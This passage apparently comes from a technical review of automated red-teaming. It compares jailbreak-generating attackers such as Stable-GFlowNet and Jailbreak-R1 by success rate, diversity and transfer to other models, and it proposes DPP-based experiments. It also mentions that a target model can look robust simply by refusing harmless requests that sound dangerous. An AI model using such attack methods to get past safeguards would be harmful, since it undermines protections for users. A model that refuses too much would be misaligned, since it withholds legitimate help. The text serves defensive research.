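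The comparison with Jailbreak-R1 does not entirely favor Stable-GFlowNet. Against the target trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, Jailbreak-R1 kept 40% of its original success rate and Stable-GFlowNet kept 24%. A larger share of Jailbreak-R1's successes therefore lay outside what the GFlowNet had covered, although Stable-GFlowNet still had many more successes in total. Against the target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, Jailbreak-R1 lost more than 90% of its success rate, which is the best evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cover a wide range.

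Some of that protection may come from the amount of data. Jailbreak-R1 supplied only about 75 successful attacks, and Kwon and colleagues duplicated the attacks from methods with so few to reach around 900. A target learns much less from these copies than it would from 900 different attacks. Training one target on only 75 of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks would make the comparison fairer.

A target can also pass this test by refusing too much. The trained copies hadn't stopped answering questions, since their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed almost the same, at about 60%. But MMLU contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a target that refused every request of that kind would look just as robust.

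A target may still have failures even when the attack success rate is low. The attackers didn't learn from the trained targets, and a new search can find more failures. Samvelyan and colleagues found some when they reran Rainbow Teaming on a model trained to refuse its attacks.

### Other judges and other targets

Stable-GFlowNet kept its lead over the other methods when the judge was changed to ShieldGemma 9B. It had 107 unique attacks, compared with 23 for Jailbreak-R1, 20 for Rainbow Teaming and 15 for the ordinary GFlowNet. Jailbreak-R1's count dropped as its success rate fell from 7.4% to 2.6%, which shows how fragile a count based on few successes can be.

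Kwon and colleagues also tried the attacks on four models that Stable-GFlowNet hadn't trained against. The table gives unique attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Attacker | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown example attacks | 24 (2.6%) | 30 (3.3%) | 4 (0%) | 78 (9%) |
| GFlowNet | 3 (11.3%) | 6 (32.2%) | 3 (3%) | 6 (31%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 31 (3.3%) | 31 (3.6%) | 15 (2%) | 69 (8%) |
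| Jailbreak-R1 | 31 (3.0%) | 46 (4.7%) | 16 (2%) | 32 (3%) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 35 (15.0%) | 52 (15.0%) | 37 (18%) | 90 (51%) |

The paper prints the success rates for the last two targets as percentages below 1, such as 0.51% for Stable-GFlowNet on GPT-OSS-20B. That rate would mean five successes, too few to form 90 clusters. The numbers make sense as fractions, so the table converts them to percentages.

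Stable-GFlowNet had the highest cluster count on all four targets, but its lead was much smaller than on the model it trained against. On Gemma 3, it was four clusters ahead of Rainbow Teaming, and the reported spread between trials was about ten. On GPT-OSS-20B, an untrained attacker with a few examples came within 12 clusters of it. Much of what Stable-GFlowNet learned was therefore specific to the model it trained against. This matters to anyone who wants a reusable set of attacks, but not to a developer who can train an attacker against each new model.

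All the attacks were single messages against small models, so the results don't show how the methods would rank on a leading model in 2026, where successes are rarer and attacks often take several turns. Lee and colleagues' first-stage GFlowNet struggled when stronger safety training in the targets made successes rarer.

### The samplers missing from the comparison

Stable-GFlowNet's comparison did not include a DPP, SVGD, VERA or Active Attacks, although the paper copied much of its set-up from Active Attacks. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare either a DPP or SVGD directly with a GFlowNet attacker.

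Adding a DPP to the comparison would take little work. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model could be trained with Park and colleagues' determinant bonus, against the same target and with the same judge and number of training queries. The cross-attack test would then show whether the determinant leads to failures that Stable-GFlowNet misses. A second test would take less compute because it needs no new attacker. A k-DPP could choose 75 of Stable-GFlowNet's 948 successes, and one target could be trained on those 75 and another on 75 picked at random. Both targets could then be tested against Jailbreak-R1 and the other attackers. If they resisted equally well, choosing with the k-DPP would not have improved the defence.
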